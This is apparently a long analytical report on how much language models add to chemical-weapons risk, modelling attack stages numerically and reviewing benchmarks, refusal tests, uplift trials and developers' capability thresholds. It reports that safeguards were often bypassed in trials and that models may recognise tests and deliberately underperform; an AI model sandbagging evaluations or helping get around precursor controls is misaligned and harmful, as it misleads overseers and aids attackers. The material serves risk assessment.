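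The numbers are much harder to find. Righetti (2025), a researcher at the non-profit institute GovAI, cites a database of attempts by violent groups and individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The database records 263 successes in 581 attempts, or 45 per cent, but only 21 in 82 for people acting alone. Righetti suspects that these rates are too high because successes are easier to observe than failures. The rates also cover only obtaining a weapon, not harming anyone with it. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that all estimates of the success rate are structured expert guesses, which nobody can check against a record of attacks. The record for chemical weapons is better, but still far too sparse to give a figure for each stage.

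### The most that help with one stage can do

If a stage has a chance *p* of succeeding, help can raise that chance to 1 at most. The overall chance of success therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/*p*, provided the other stages stay the same. This limit is about 1.11 for a stage that already succeeds nine times in ten, and 10 for a stage that succeeds one time in ten.

The figures in this example are invented:

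| Help from a model | Method | Materials | Production | Delivery | Chance of success | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0054 | 1 |
| Perfect recipe | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0060 | 1.11 |
| Guidance | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0144 | 2.67 |
| Both | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0160 | 2.96 |

In 10,000 attempts, 54 would succeed without a language model. A perfect recipe would add six successes, and guidance would add 90. Even with guidance, production would still fail four times out of five, and delivery would fail more than half the time.

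The result reverses if finding a method is hard. If the chance of finding one is 0.3 instead of 0.9, only 18 attempts in 10,000 succeed without a model. A perfect recipe raises that to 60, or 3.3 times as many, while the same guidance as before raises it to 48. In this example, the perfect recipe adds more risk whenever the chance of finding a method is below 0.375. Which kind of help is more dangerous therefore depends on which stages are hard for a particular person and agent. Lack of a method does not seem to have been the decisive obstacle in the best-known past cases, but those cases leave out anyone who gave up while searching for one.

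When both the method and the later stages are hard, a recipe and guidance together do much more than either alone. In the reversed example, they raise the number of successes from 18 to 160, nearly nine times as many. The experts Righetti interviewed about bioterrorism similarly said that no single barrier would stop every attempt, and that removing several could have a multiplicative effect.

Scarce materials reduce all these figures without changing the ratios. If the chance of getting materials is 0.02 instead of 0.2, the original example gives 5.4 successes in 10,000 attempts without a model, 6 with a perfect recipe and 14.4 with guidance. In this case, guidance nearly triples the chance of success but adds less than one success per thousand attempts. Even perfect help with everything else could not raise the overall chance above 0.02.

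Anterola and colleagues likewise argue that, for biological weapons, very large gains at the stages that depend on information may achieve little while the physical stages remain hard. They consider this reassurance temporary because automation could turn some physical problems into ones that software can solve.

### How one stage affects another

The 1/*p* limit applies only to help that stays within one stage, and a recipe may also help with later stages. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) considers early stages of a cyberattack that the analyst has already given a 100 per cent chance of success. Help with those stages cannot raise that figure, so any benefit has to be counted as better odds at later stages. Similarly, someone who would have found a usable method anyway might make fewer mistakes with a clearer one. If a perfect recipe also raised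 the chance of production from 0.1 to 0.12, the overall chance would be 0.0072. That is a rise of a third instead of a ninth, though still only half of what guidance achieves in the example.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling* acknowledges that treating each stage as a pass or a fail is also a simplification, because partial success can affect later stages. Partial success is common in chemistry. A weak or impure batch might count as a success at production but make delivery less likely to hurt anyone, as happened with the Islamic State's mustard.

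People also differ in ability, and someone who does well at one stage will often do well at the next. Righetti thinks that people who succeed at difficult laboratory work are likely to be unusually capable or determined, so he raised his estimate of their chance of completing the rest of a biological attack. This can change the overall estimate a lot. Suppose that a tenth of attackers are competent, with a 0.55 chance of success at production and 0.75 at delivery, while the rest have chances of 0.05 and 0.25. The average chances are 0.1 and 0.3, as in the example above, which multiply to 0.03. But the true chance of getting through both stages is 0.0525, because the competent tenth account for most of the successes.

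Suppose a model raises the less competent group's chance of succeeding at production from 0.05 to 0.3 and changes nothing else. The average chance of success at production more than triples, but the chance of completing both production and delivery only doubles, because many of the people who now reach delivery are bad at it. An uplift trial that measured only success at production would therefore overstate the effect on attacks, unless the model also helped with delivery.

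Other mistakes make an attack look less likely than it is. A forum post called *the multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50 per cent chance, which comes to under 2 per cent overall. After Trump had passed four of them, the same method gave him 25 per cent, while prediction markets gave him 74. According to the post, the main problem is that forecasters tend to forget to adjust each chance for success at earlier stages. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* adds that people overlook alternative routes, and that listing enough stages can push the apparent probability of anything towards zero.

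Anterola and colleagues account for alternative routes by calculating the chance that at least one of them works. If a stage has two independent routes, each with a 0.2 chance of success, the chance of getting through it is 0.36. They do this for acquisition and delivery, and warn that a single small number for either stage would understate the risk. Alternatives probably add more to the risk from guidance than to the risk from recipes, because a fixed text usually describes one method and an adviser can suggest another when that fails.

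### Whether more people would try

The calculation so far assumes a fixed number of attempts, but easy answers could raise it. Someone who asks out of curiosity how an agent is made, and gets a clear and confident reply, may decide that the project is feasible. Asking for a recipe takes almost no commitment, so recipes could matter more than the 11 per cent increase in the example suggests. If perfect recipes also doubled the number of attempts, there would be 120 successes for every 54 before, a 2.2-fold increase that is not far short of the effect of guidance. Doubling is a generous assumption, though, and people drawn in by an easy answer are probably less committed than those who would have tried anyway. If the newcomers were half as likely to succeed, the total would be 90.

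*Toward Quantitative Modeling* points out that there may be no attempts at all without the model. In that case, all the harm is additional, and it can't be expressed as a multiple of the baseline because the baseline is zero.

Righetti's estimates for biological weapons allow for AI making capable people more likely to attempt an attack. He imagined an AI system that enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that could also help plan an attack. He assumed that graduates and people without such degrees would become twice as likely to try if they could make a virus, but that biologists with doctorates would not. In his calculation, the number of people able to make one rose elevenfold, but the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker rose only about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1 per cent. This was partly because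 most of the newly able people were non-specialists, whom he thought much less likely to try. The 1 per cent estimate is very rough, with a 90 per cent range of 0.15 to 13 per cent. The figures don't carry over to chemistry, but the calculation shows that a large rise in ability need not produce an equally large rise in attacks.

Some risk analysts object to using the formula for terrorism at all. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can gather information and choose the option most likely to work. The number of attempts therefore depends partly on the chance of success. A patient attacker who waits for good odds will make fewer attempts, each more likely to succeed.

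Better information can make an attack less likely but a successful attack more likely. In an example from Brown and Cox, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, with 60 per cent. Without further research, he picks B and certainly attacks. If he can find out in advance whether each plan will work, he attacks only when at least one will, which happens 72 per cent of the time. Brown and Cox present this as a reduced threat, but all of those attacks succeed, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 per cent.

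A language model that gave accurate advice might convince a novice that the project was hopeless, but it might also keep a more capable person from choosing a method that would have failed. In the invented example, the chance of success stays below 2 per cent even with guidance, so the project is unlikely to attract anyone who could use a conventional weapon instead.

Inaccurate advice can create false confidence. Alexe reports that analysts believe chatbots can increase "procedural confidence" in people with some relevant background by combining scattered information into a plan and suggesting the order of steps. If the plan is bad, the person may waste months on it, get hurt or attract attention. Some of these outcomes are good for the public, although an accident with a toxic chemical can also injure neighbours.

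A longer project also leaves the person more time to give themselves away. Righetti cites one study in which 26 per cent of lone attackers revealed specific intentions, and another in which 76 per cent leaked something about their plans. However, he also cites research in which lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days, more than five years, between their first preparations and arrest. Detection can therefore be slow, although it is unclear how much illegal activity there was to detect for most of that time. False confidence probably leads to wasted effort more often than to a prompt arrest.

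### Help that increases the amount

Anterola and colleagues' calculation for cyberattacks let a language model change the number of attacks and their chance of success, but held the harm per successful attack constant. Holding harm constant would leave out an important factor for chemical weapons, whose harm grows with the amount of agent.

A recipe can affect the amount too, but larger quantities tend to bring new problems that depend on the person's equipment and on what has already gone wrong, and those call for guidance. In the original example, guidance multiplied the chance of success by 2.67. If it also doubled the average harm of a successful attack, expected harm would rise 5.3 times. (Doubling the amount would not necessarily double the harm, since an attacker may be unable to deliver the extra agent effectively.)

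Scarce materials also limit this gain, because no advice can help someone make more than their materials allow. Legal controls on materials therefore reduce both the chance of success and the harm from attacks that still succeed.

### Whether information can weaken controls on materials

In the example, advice cannot make materials easier to obtain. Jogalekar (2025) disputes this in *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion piece for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He writes that there are no publicly documented attempts by amateurs to make nerve agents, and attributes this to controls on materials rather than a lack of chemical know-how. But those controls rely partly on lists of named chemicals, and he argues that language models and other chemistry software can help people get around the lists. He therefore calls the boundary between physical access and knowledge "porous".

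Lists of controlled chemicals are also slow to change. Jogalekar notes that 27 months passed between the first use of a Novichok nerve agent and its addition to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

If he is right, help with materials could matter more than anything else a model does, because the 1/*p* limit is highest where the barrier is strongest. If the chance of success at the materials stage is 0.02, raising it to 0.04 would double the overall chance of success, even if the person's laboratory skills did not improve. Recipes would also be more worrying, because a recipe for a less closely controlled method would mainly affect the materials stage.

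Jogalekar says these tools make nerve-agent attacks "marginally but consequentially more probable", but he does not predict that they will lead to mass casualties.

Materials would probably remain an obstacle. Avoiding the listed chemicals would not make the project legal, because the Convention's ban depends on purpose. The person would also still have to obtain chemicals and equipment, and a supplier can become suspicious of an order even if the substance is not on a list. Bajema and Zarka report that large quantities of precursors are still hard to acquire and that the risks of accidental exposure and detection are high.

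An unfamiliar method may also be harder to carry out. If it doubled the chance of obtaining materials but halved the chance of production, the overall chance would not change. A model that planned the method and helped when it went wrong could prevent some of the drop in the chance of production. Jogalekar's argument is therefore more convincing for a recipe combined with guidance than for a recipe alone.

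Bajema and Zarka's findings partly support him. They concluded that, for chemical weapons, AI is most useful in acquisition and in planning and improving the synthesis, and less useful in weaponisation. They still expected it to lower the barrier for newcomers only slightly. Only 17 to 34 specialists answered each of their survey questions on chemical weapons.

### Who gains most

A state with trained chemists and suitable plants already has a high chance of success at most stages, so neither a recipe nor guidance from a public chatbot can add much. The experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed thought capable states had the most to gain from AI, but they meant custom systems built on secret or proprietary data, which could speed up research and improve production. However, AI specialists and weapons specialists rarely work in the same teams.

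Organised groups can divide up the work, so they need outside help only with the stages that no member can manage. Their weakness is that more people know about the plan. Research on lone attackers cited by Righetti found that terrorist groups lasted an average of only 370 days from first preparations to arrest, about a fifth as long as individuals. Guidance could spare a group from having to tell another specialist about the plan, a difficulty that Aum Shinrikyo faced. A recipe helps much less with this, because the group would probably still need the specialist to make it work.

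The comparison between novices and trained chemists depends on whether one looks at ratios or absolute numbers. Suppose that a novice has chances of 0.5 for the method, 0.1 for materials, 0.02 for production and 0.2 for delivery, while a chemist working alone has 0.95, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Without a model, the novice would succeed twice in 10,000 attempts and the chemist 342 times. (These figures are invented too.)

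A perfect recipe would double the novice's chance of a successful attack and raise the chemist's by about 5 per cent. Guidance that raised the probability of successful production to 0.06 for the novice and 0.6 for the chemist would triple the novice's chance of an attack and multiply the chemist's by 1.5. Although both kinds of help increase the novice's chance by a larger ratio, guidance adds only four successes per 10,000 attempts for the novice, compared with 171 for the chemist. Novices would have to make about 43 times as many attempts as chemists for guidance to add the same number of attacks.

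Bajema and Zarka's expert respondents judged that AI was "an accelerator, not an equaliser", and that among people seeking chemical weapons, those with some background in chemistry would benefit most. Many thought that anyone who needed AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers. This may underestimate how much a beginner would gain from a model that can keep giving help until the work succeeds.

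Novices could still matter more because there are so many of them. In his work on biology, Righetti counted about 150,000 people with doctorates and the relevant laboratory experience, and 20 million science and engineering graduates. He also assumed that, among people able to make a virus, those with doctorates were ten times as likely as the graduates to try. There is no reliable count of how many novices or trained chemists would try to make a chemical weapon in a given year, so it is uncertain which group accounts for more of the added risk.

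## What tests of models measure

Tests of language models could supply some of the missing numbers. Developers and outside researchers already run many of them, but most measure one narrow thing.

| Kind of test | A high score suggests | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | The model knows facts that a recipe or an adviser would draw on | Whether it would share them or could apply them to a practical problem |
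| Refusal tests | The safeguards work on requests like those in the test | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Fault-finding questions | The model can diagnose a problem that someone has described well | Whether a novice would notice the problem and describe it |
| Graded written plans | People write better plans with the model | Whether they could carry the plans out |
| Laboratory trials | The model helps people complete that task | Whether it would help with a different task, or with a whole attack |

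Multiple-choice questions mostly measure whether a model can supply recipes, because they test fixed knowledge. Refusal tests can cover recipes or guidance, depending on the requests. The other three kinds of test mainly measure guidance, although a plan can also improve because the model supplied a recipe.

### Multiple-choice questions on chemistry

Several developers use WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the WMDP benchmark. It has 408 four-option multiple-choice questions on topics that include general chemistry, synthesis, purification, procurement and deployment. One developer, Reflection, used it to test Beam, a model that anyone can download. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the questions cover prerequisites and components of weapons work but leave out information too sensitive for public release. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a model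 could write a correct recipe.

Reflection compared Beam with other downloadable models on a test that it describes as a measure of knowledge relevant to chemical threats. Scores ranged from 58.6 to 78.2 per cent, and Beam got 62.4. The company says the test does not directly measure the ability to develop or use a chemical weapon.

Guessing accounts for part of these scores. If a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, Beam answered about half the questions correctly without guessing, and the best model about 71 per cent.

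Human experts did worse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) puts their score at 43.3 per cent, which by the same formula means they knew about a quarter of the answers. It reports that all the leading models it covered scored well above that by July 2025. The comparison suggests that specialist facts are no longer scarce for someone with a chatbot that will share them. The higher scores don't make the models better chemists, because chemists specialise and much of what they learn at the bench doesn't fit a question with four options.

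The format of the test also affects the score. Reflection compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the letters A to D and took the most probable letter as the answer. The models wrote nothing, so they could not refuse, and refusals did not lower their scores. They also could not work through the problem before answering, so the scores may understate what they could do with time to reason.

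On tests where models write their answers, refusals can easily be mistaken for ignorance. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, has the same weights (the internal numbers set in training) as GPT-6 Astra but a looser limit on what it will answer. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that, on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent of the questions and got 78.3 per cent right, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 per cent and got 63.3 per cent right. Because the weights are the same, the 15-point gap is unlikely to reflect a difference in knowledge.

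OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate the ability that safety training may hide. This raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score to 85.0 per cent, from below the 80 per cent that the company treats as a sign of high capability. The questions were about biology, but the way refusals are counted would affect scores in any subject.

### Refusal rates

Refusal tests measure whether a model will answer harmful requests. ChemSafetyBench, for example, has questions about the properties of chemicals, whether their uses are legal and how to make them. The chemistry section of SOSBench consists of hazardous requests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that two of the models tested in mid-2025 refused only 31.1 and 33.7 per cent of those requests. On another set of harmful chemical questions, one small model refused 92.7 per cent, while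 most of the others refused much less often. These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current safeguards.

A low refusal rate means that a model answers dangerous questions, but the answers may be wrong. BioTIER, a biological refusal test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, counts any substantive reply as an answer, even if it is incorrect or incomplete. A high refusal rate is also ambiguous, because a model could achieve it by refusing everything, so BioTIER includes harmless requests too. The model Beam refused 64.6 per cent of the dangerous requests and answered 97.2 per cent of the harmless ones.

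For chemistry, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) found in *onepot-Bench 0* that models able to tell well-known controlled substances from harmless compounds may still misjudge unfamiliar ones. They think the models may be memorising without a deeper understanding of harm. If so, a good refusal score may not hold for chemicals outside the test.

A score also applies only to one version of a model with one set of safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests done before OpenAI released the model in November 2026. An early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests in one biological test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. Within a few weeks, testers could therefore have published a refusal rate near zero or one of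 100 per cent for nominally the same model.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt defeats a model's chemical weapons safeguards at 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

Tests made up of separate requests are suited to measuring whether a model gives out recipes, because someone who asks for a recipe has to name what they want. A person seeking production guidance often does not have to name it, so a model with an excellent refusal score might still help them by answering a long series of ordinary questions.

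### Fault-finding and laboratory judgement

Troubleshooting questions come closer to testing guidance. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. In the version that Reflection used, each question has four to ten statements, and the model must pick all the true ones and no others, so lucky guesses are rare. Beam got 52 per cent right, compared with 21.1 per cent for human experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports 59 per cent on a version with images, where experts averaged 22.1 per cent.

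These scores suggest that a model can often diagnose a fault once somebody has described it properly. But the question writers supplied the descriptions and knew which details mattered, so a high score is evidence only about diagnosis.

An expert can also get more from an unreliable model than a novice can. In a test of designing DNA fragments, Beam succeeded in 82.1 per cent of its completed attempts, but it solved all ten problems at least once in three tries. Someone who can recognise a correct design can keep asking until one appears, while anyone else has a success rate closer to 82 per cent.

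Wang and colleagues' work is the nearest equivalent for chemistry. They tested 13 models from six providers on general chemistry questions and unpublished laboratory data. The leading models generally did well on basic questions about molecules but significantly worse on SynthBench, the suite's synthesis section. The researchers conclude that there is a pronounced gap between chemical knowledge and the judgement that experiments require. Their company, Onepot AI, keeps the test private, which makes the result harder to check but also makes it less likely that the models had seen the answers in training.

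This finding is a good reason not to treat a WMDP-Chem score as a measure of practical help. It may not hold for later models, because models have repeatedly improved on tests that were hard for them at first. It also concerns models working alone, and a chemist using one could supply some of the judgement the model lacks.

Short questions can miss weaknesses that appear over a longer project. On Anthropic's automated biological tests, Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, sometimes slightly better. The company also gave each model 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan a protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 failed in both of its runs. In one, it gave up on part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs. These were only three runs of a harmless biology task, but they suggest that short tests may not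 predict how well a model would support somebody through weeks of work.

### What developers report about chemistry

Developers' published tests concentrate on biology. All five tests in the chemical and biological part of Claude Opus 5's system card were biological. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming for the model, in which experts would probe it for dangerous chemical help. Anthropic also ran no trials with people, because it judged that the model did not go beyond what Mythos 5 could already do. It does monitor use of the model for chemical risks and maintains classifiers, separate programs that block the most worrying chemical weapons content.

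Anthropic nonetheless treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with a basic technical background, though it acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident about this. It reasons that Opus 5 is broadly more capable than earlier models to which it had already given the same rating as a precaution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gives that model the same rating. This inference from general ability is a sensible basis for keeping safeguards in place, but it provides little evidence of how much the models would help with chemistry in particular.

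OpenAI also rates biology and chemistry together. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates both versions of GPT-6.2 "High" for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests under the joint heading, and all of them concern biology. The addendum also includes a medicinal chemistry test, but OpenAI presents it as evidence of the model's benefits. According to Infobae, the score on that test rose from 28.9 per cent for the previous version to 49.6 per cent. Progress in drug design does not translate directly into help for a novice poisoner, but a rating that covers chemistry would be easier to assess if chemical results contributed to it.

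*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes testing the model on WMDP-Chem and on a set of chemical images that specialists collected. For each chemical, the specialists wrote accurate responses to safe questions and criteria for refusing dangerous ones. The model's scores on the knowledge tests were typical of leading models. Amazon also ran trials with human participants.

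Reflection rated Beam's chemical risk as "Limited", the same rating it gave for biology. It reasoned that the model knew about as much chemistry as other downloadable models and that its knowledge was at the level of publicly available science. Comparing each new model with those already available is a fair way to judge one release, but it can hide a trend. If each of ten successive models increased an attacker's chance of success by 5 per cent over the one before, each increase would look small, but together they would raise it by 63 per cent.

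Low scores may also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi worries that a model might deliberately underperform, though he says his worry is general and not mainly based on the biological scores, some of which had slipped slightly.

Skill at troubleshooting probably carries over from biology to chemistry, but knowledge of viruses and skill at designing DNA do not. A developer with excellent biological tests may therefore know something about how well its model troubleshoots but very little about the model's knowledge of chemical weapons production.

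### Graded plans and the threshold exceedance framework

Graded plans measure what people produce with a model's help, so the results depend on the user as well as the model. Gupta and colleagues found no material gain in chemical plans in their July 2026 study of attack plans. They designed the study to demonstrate a more general method, their threshold exceedance framework, which is meant to make studies comparable by setting out in advance who should take part, what kind of attack they should plan and what counts as dangerous help.

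The participants must be non-experts within a stated range of education. The plans must cover production and use, for an attack intended to cause at least 100 casualties. The team concludes that a model provides uplift only if it materially improves on public tools, teaches as well as an expert would, gives real instruction rather than general information, and is reliable enough for non-experts to succeed.

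The study included 527 non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. At least two technical and two operational specialists marked each plan. Only the radiological plans showed a material improvement. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model scored below the thresholds in a follow-up test. The method can therefore detect at least some effects, so the negative chemical result is more informative than if every result had been negative.

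But a model can have a real effect and still miss a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that marks have a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, and that the team corrects for 30 comparisons to avoid false alarms. With groups the size of the chemical ones, a true improvement of ten points in plans written from scratch would pass the test only about a third of the time. The framework also requires an improvement in revised plans, so it would miss a real effect even more often. Requiring both is a deliberate guard against noise, but it excludes a model that only helped people improve existing plans from counting as providing material uplift.

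A more basic problem with the reliability criterion is that the specialists' estimates of the plans' chances of success did not match the historical record. Gupta and colleagues compared the average estimates with a database of 387 chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent. Of these, 214 (about 55 per cent) led to the use of an agent and 11 (about 3 per cent) caused at least 100 casualties. The technical specialists gave the model-assisted chemical plans an average chance of about 11 per cent of delivering the weapon, well below the historical figure, and an 11 per cent chance of causing mass casualties, well above it.

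These two estimates are hard to reconcile. If delivery and mass casualties are equally likely, almost every delivered weapon must cause at least 100 casualties. In the historical record, only about 5 per cent of the plots that led to the use of an agent caused that many. The specialists may have put too much weight on the goal stated in the scenario, or found such small probabilities hard to judge. The criterion also includes no comparison with people who had no model, so a set of plans could exceed the thresholds even if the model had contributed nothing.

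The choice of participants limits the result as well. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with chemistry degrees, reasoning that they could already plan an attack without help. That makes sense if the aim is to test whether a model creates new attackers. But the specialists Bajema and Zarka surveyed expected people with some background in chemistry to benefit most, and a study of non-experts cannot test that.

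The framework's best feature is making such disagreements visible. Another team could keep the basic design but include trained chemists, add a group that revises its plans without a model, and drop the reliability thresholds.

### Trials on paper and on computers

Nearly all the human trials that Gupta and colleagues summarise are about biology. Only one of the ten earlier studies in their comparison, a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 participants, covered other kinds of weapon, and it found no significant gain.

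Early trials found no significant benefit from access to models. In a RAND trial, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with models from the summer of 2023 and some without, and the quality of their plans did not differ significantly. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild gain on biological tasks, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

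Later models produced larger gains. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with eight to ten participants in each group. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the group without a model, and the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. With so few people, a couple of unusually good or bad plans could change these ratios a lot. The ratios also don't measure the absolute quality of the plans.

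Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, worked with SecureBio and academic researchers on a larger study of novices. Some had a scientific or technical background and could program in Python, while others came from the humanities. One group had only internet search and the other had several leading models. They attempted ten tasks, all on computers, in subjects such as virology troubleshooting. The longest took up to 13 hours. Novices got 17 per cent of answers right with models and 5 per cent without.

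The novices with models did better on nearly all the tasks and beat experts on several. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported no meaningful difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. However, the best model alone often did better than novices using models. The novices apparently didn't get everything the models could offer, perhaps because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

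On one long virology task, the models' advantage did not follow the usual pattern. Scale Labs thinks this was because participants had received a key reference paper, which left less for a model to add. If so, part of the uplift measured on other tasks may have come from finding and presenting written knowledge, which is closer to what a recipe provides than to what guidance provides. This is only weak evidence because it comes from one task.

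Reflection's trial shows how little can be learned from a very small study. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus, half using Beam and half using a rival model called Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One person's score of 56 made up about 85 per cent of the Kimi K3 group's total, and without it the group's average would have been about 1.1.

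Reflection concluded that neither model offers material help to novices with biological weapons. The low scores are consistent with that, but the trial had no group without a model, so it could only compare one model with another, not measure uplift over ordinary tools.

### Trials in biological laboratories

Public laboratory trials are rarer. Anthropic ran one with eight people in 2025 and found no evidence of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), by Romero-Severson and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five people worked with AI and five without. The AI group tended to do better, but the pilot was too small to support a conclusion.

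The most informative trial so far is *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues. They preregistered the trial and randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without models from mid-2025. In groups of about 76, roughly four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with five without (6.6 per cent). Gupta and colleagues summarise the other results as a modest benefit at intermediate stages.

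This is good evidence against a dramatic effect, at least for those models and that work, but it does not rule out a useful one. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with an increase of up to about six percentage points, which would nearly double the success rate. The models were also much weaker than those available at the end of 2026.

The contrast with the computer-based studies is still striking, and it has several plausible explanations. A written answer can be correct without anyone pipetting accurately or keeping cells alive. A grader may accept a plan that omits a small practical step the experiment needs to succeed. People in a laboratory also have to keep track of what they have done, and the model depends on what they report.

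Completing a sequence requires success at every stage. Suppose there are five stages and a novice has a 55 per cent chance of success at each. About 5 per cent of novices will finish (0.55^5). If a model raises the chance at each stage to 60 per cent, about 7.8 per cent will finish. That is a relative increase of more than half, but a trial of 153 people would probably be too small to detect it. A model can therefore give modest help at each stage without producing a clear difference in how many trial participants finish.

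For chemistry, the low completion rates are only a general warning that written success can overstate practical success. Chemistry may tolerate more error than work with living cells, but mistakes with a toxic product are more dangerous.

### How a chemical laboratory trial could work

None of the ten studies in the comparison is a chemical laboratory trial, and no such trial appears to have been published elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows work with toxic chemicals for protective purposes, but no government is likely to let untrained volunteers make a nerve agent. One mistake could kill them, and a successful trial would teach them to make a chemical weapon.

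A safe trial would need a harmless task that requires some of the same general laboratory skills, like those *We Need a Baseline for LLM-Aided Experiments* suggested. Organisers could provide the materials, supervise the work and have an independent laboratory measure the amount and purity of what people made. They could include a harmless fault to see who noticed it and whether a model helped them correct it. They would also need a group with only a fixed protocol, to separate the value of guidance from that of a recipe.

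Biological tests already use stand-ins. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra worked through a simulated laboratory project on three harmless organisms. A simulation is safer and cheaper than a real laboratory, but this one involved no novice who could make mistakes in technique or judgement.

A trial using a harmless chemical task would overstate an attacker's chances in some respects, because participants would not have to obtain controlled materials, hide their work or protect themselves from a deadly product. However, they would have less time than a determined attacker, who might practise for months. A model may also answer questions about a harmless product more readily than questions about a weapon, so the trial would measure what the model can do but not necessarily what its safeguards would allow.

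The difficulty of the task largely determines how many people a trial needs. If 5 per cent of novices succeed without a model, researchers need about 430 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling to 10 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If 30 per cent succeed unaided, about 90 people per group are enough to detect a rise to 50 per cent. An easier task would make a trial more practical, but its results would be less informative about work that nearly all novices fail.

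## How company policies, laws and safeguards treat the two concerns

Developers and legislators cannot wait for such a trial, so they have already set limits on dangerous help. The wording of those limits determines whether a recipe alone would exceed them.

### What the capability thresholds cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) contain similar ones. The table summarizes their terms. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

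| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the help has to achieve | Could a recipe alone meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | They can make or obtain a weapon and deploy it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Very unlikely |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | The model replaces a world-leading specialist in designing and deploying a novel weapon | No |
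| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | They can create a known biological or chemical threat | Possibly |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | The expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model and its equipment make a biological threat without people | No |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Expected harm rises on a severe scale | In principle |
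| Meta, High | Less skilled actors for known weapons, skilled actors for worse ones | They get significantly closer to a catastrophic outcome | Unlikely |
| Meta, Critical | The same | They can bring about a catastrophic outcome that would be out of reach without the model | Unlikely |

A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, and a recipe gives no help with deployment. The "and" matters. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the threshold, which covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons. With "or", a very good recipe could have qualified by helping with production alone. (The same document also paraphrases the threshold with "and", so the change may not have been deliberate.)

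CB-1 also applies only to weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This makes the threshold harder to reach for chemical weapons than for biological ones, because an attacker has to produce and deliver all of the chemical that does the harm. A model could help someone poison a family and still be well below CB-1.

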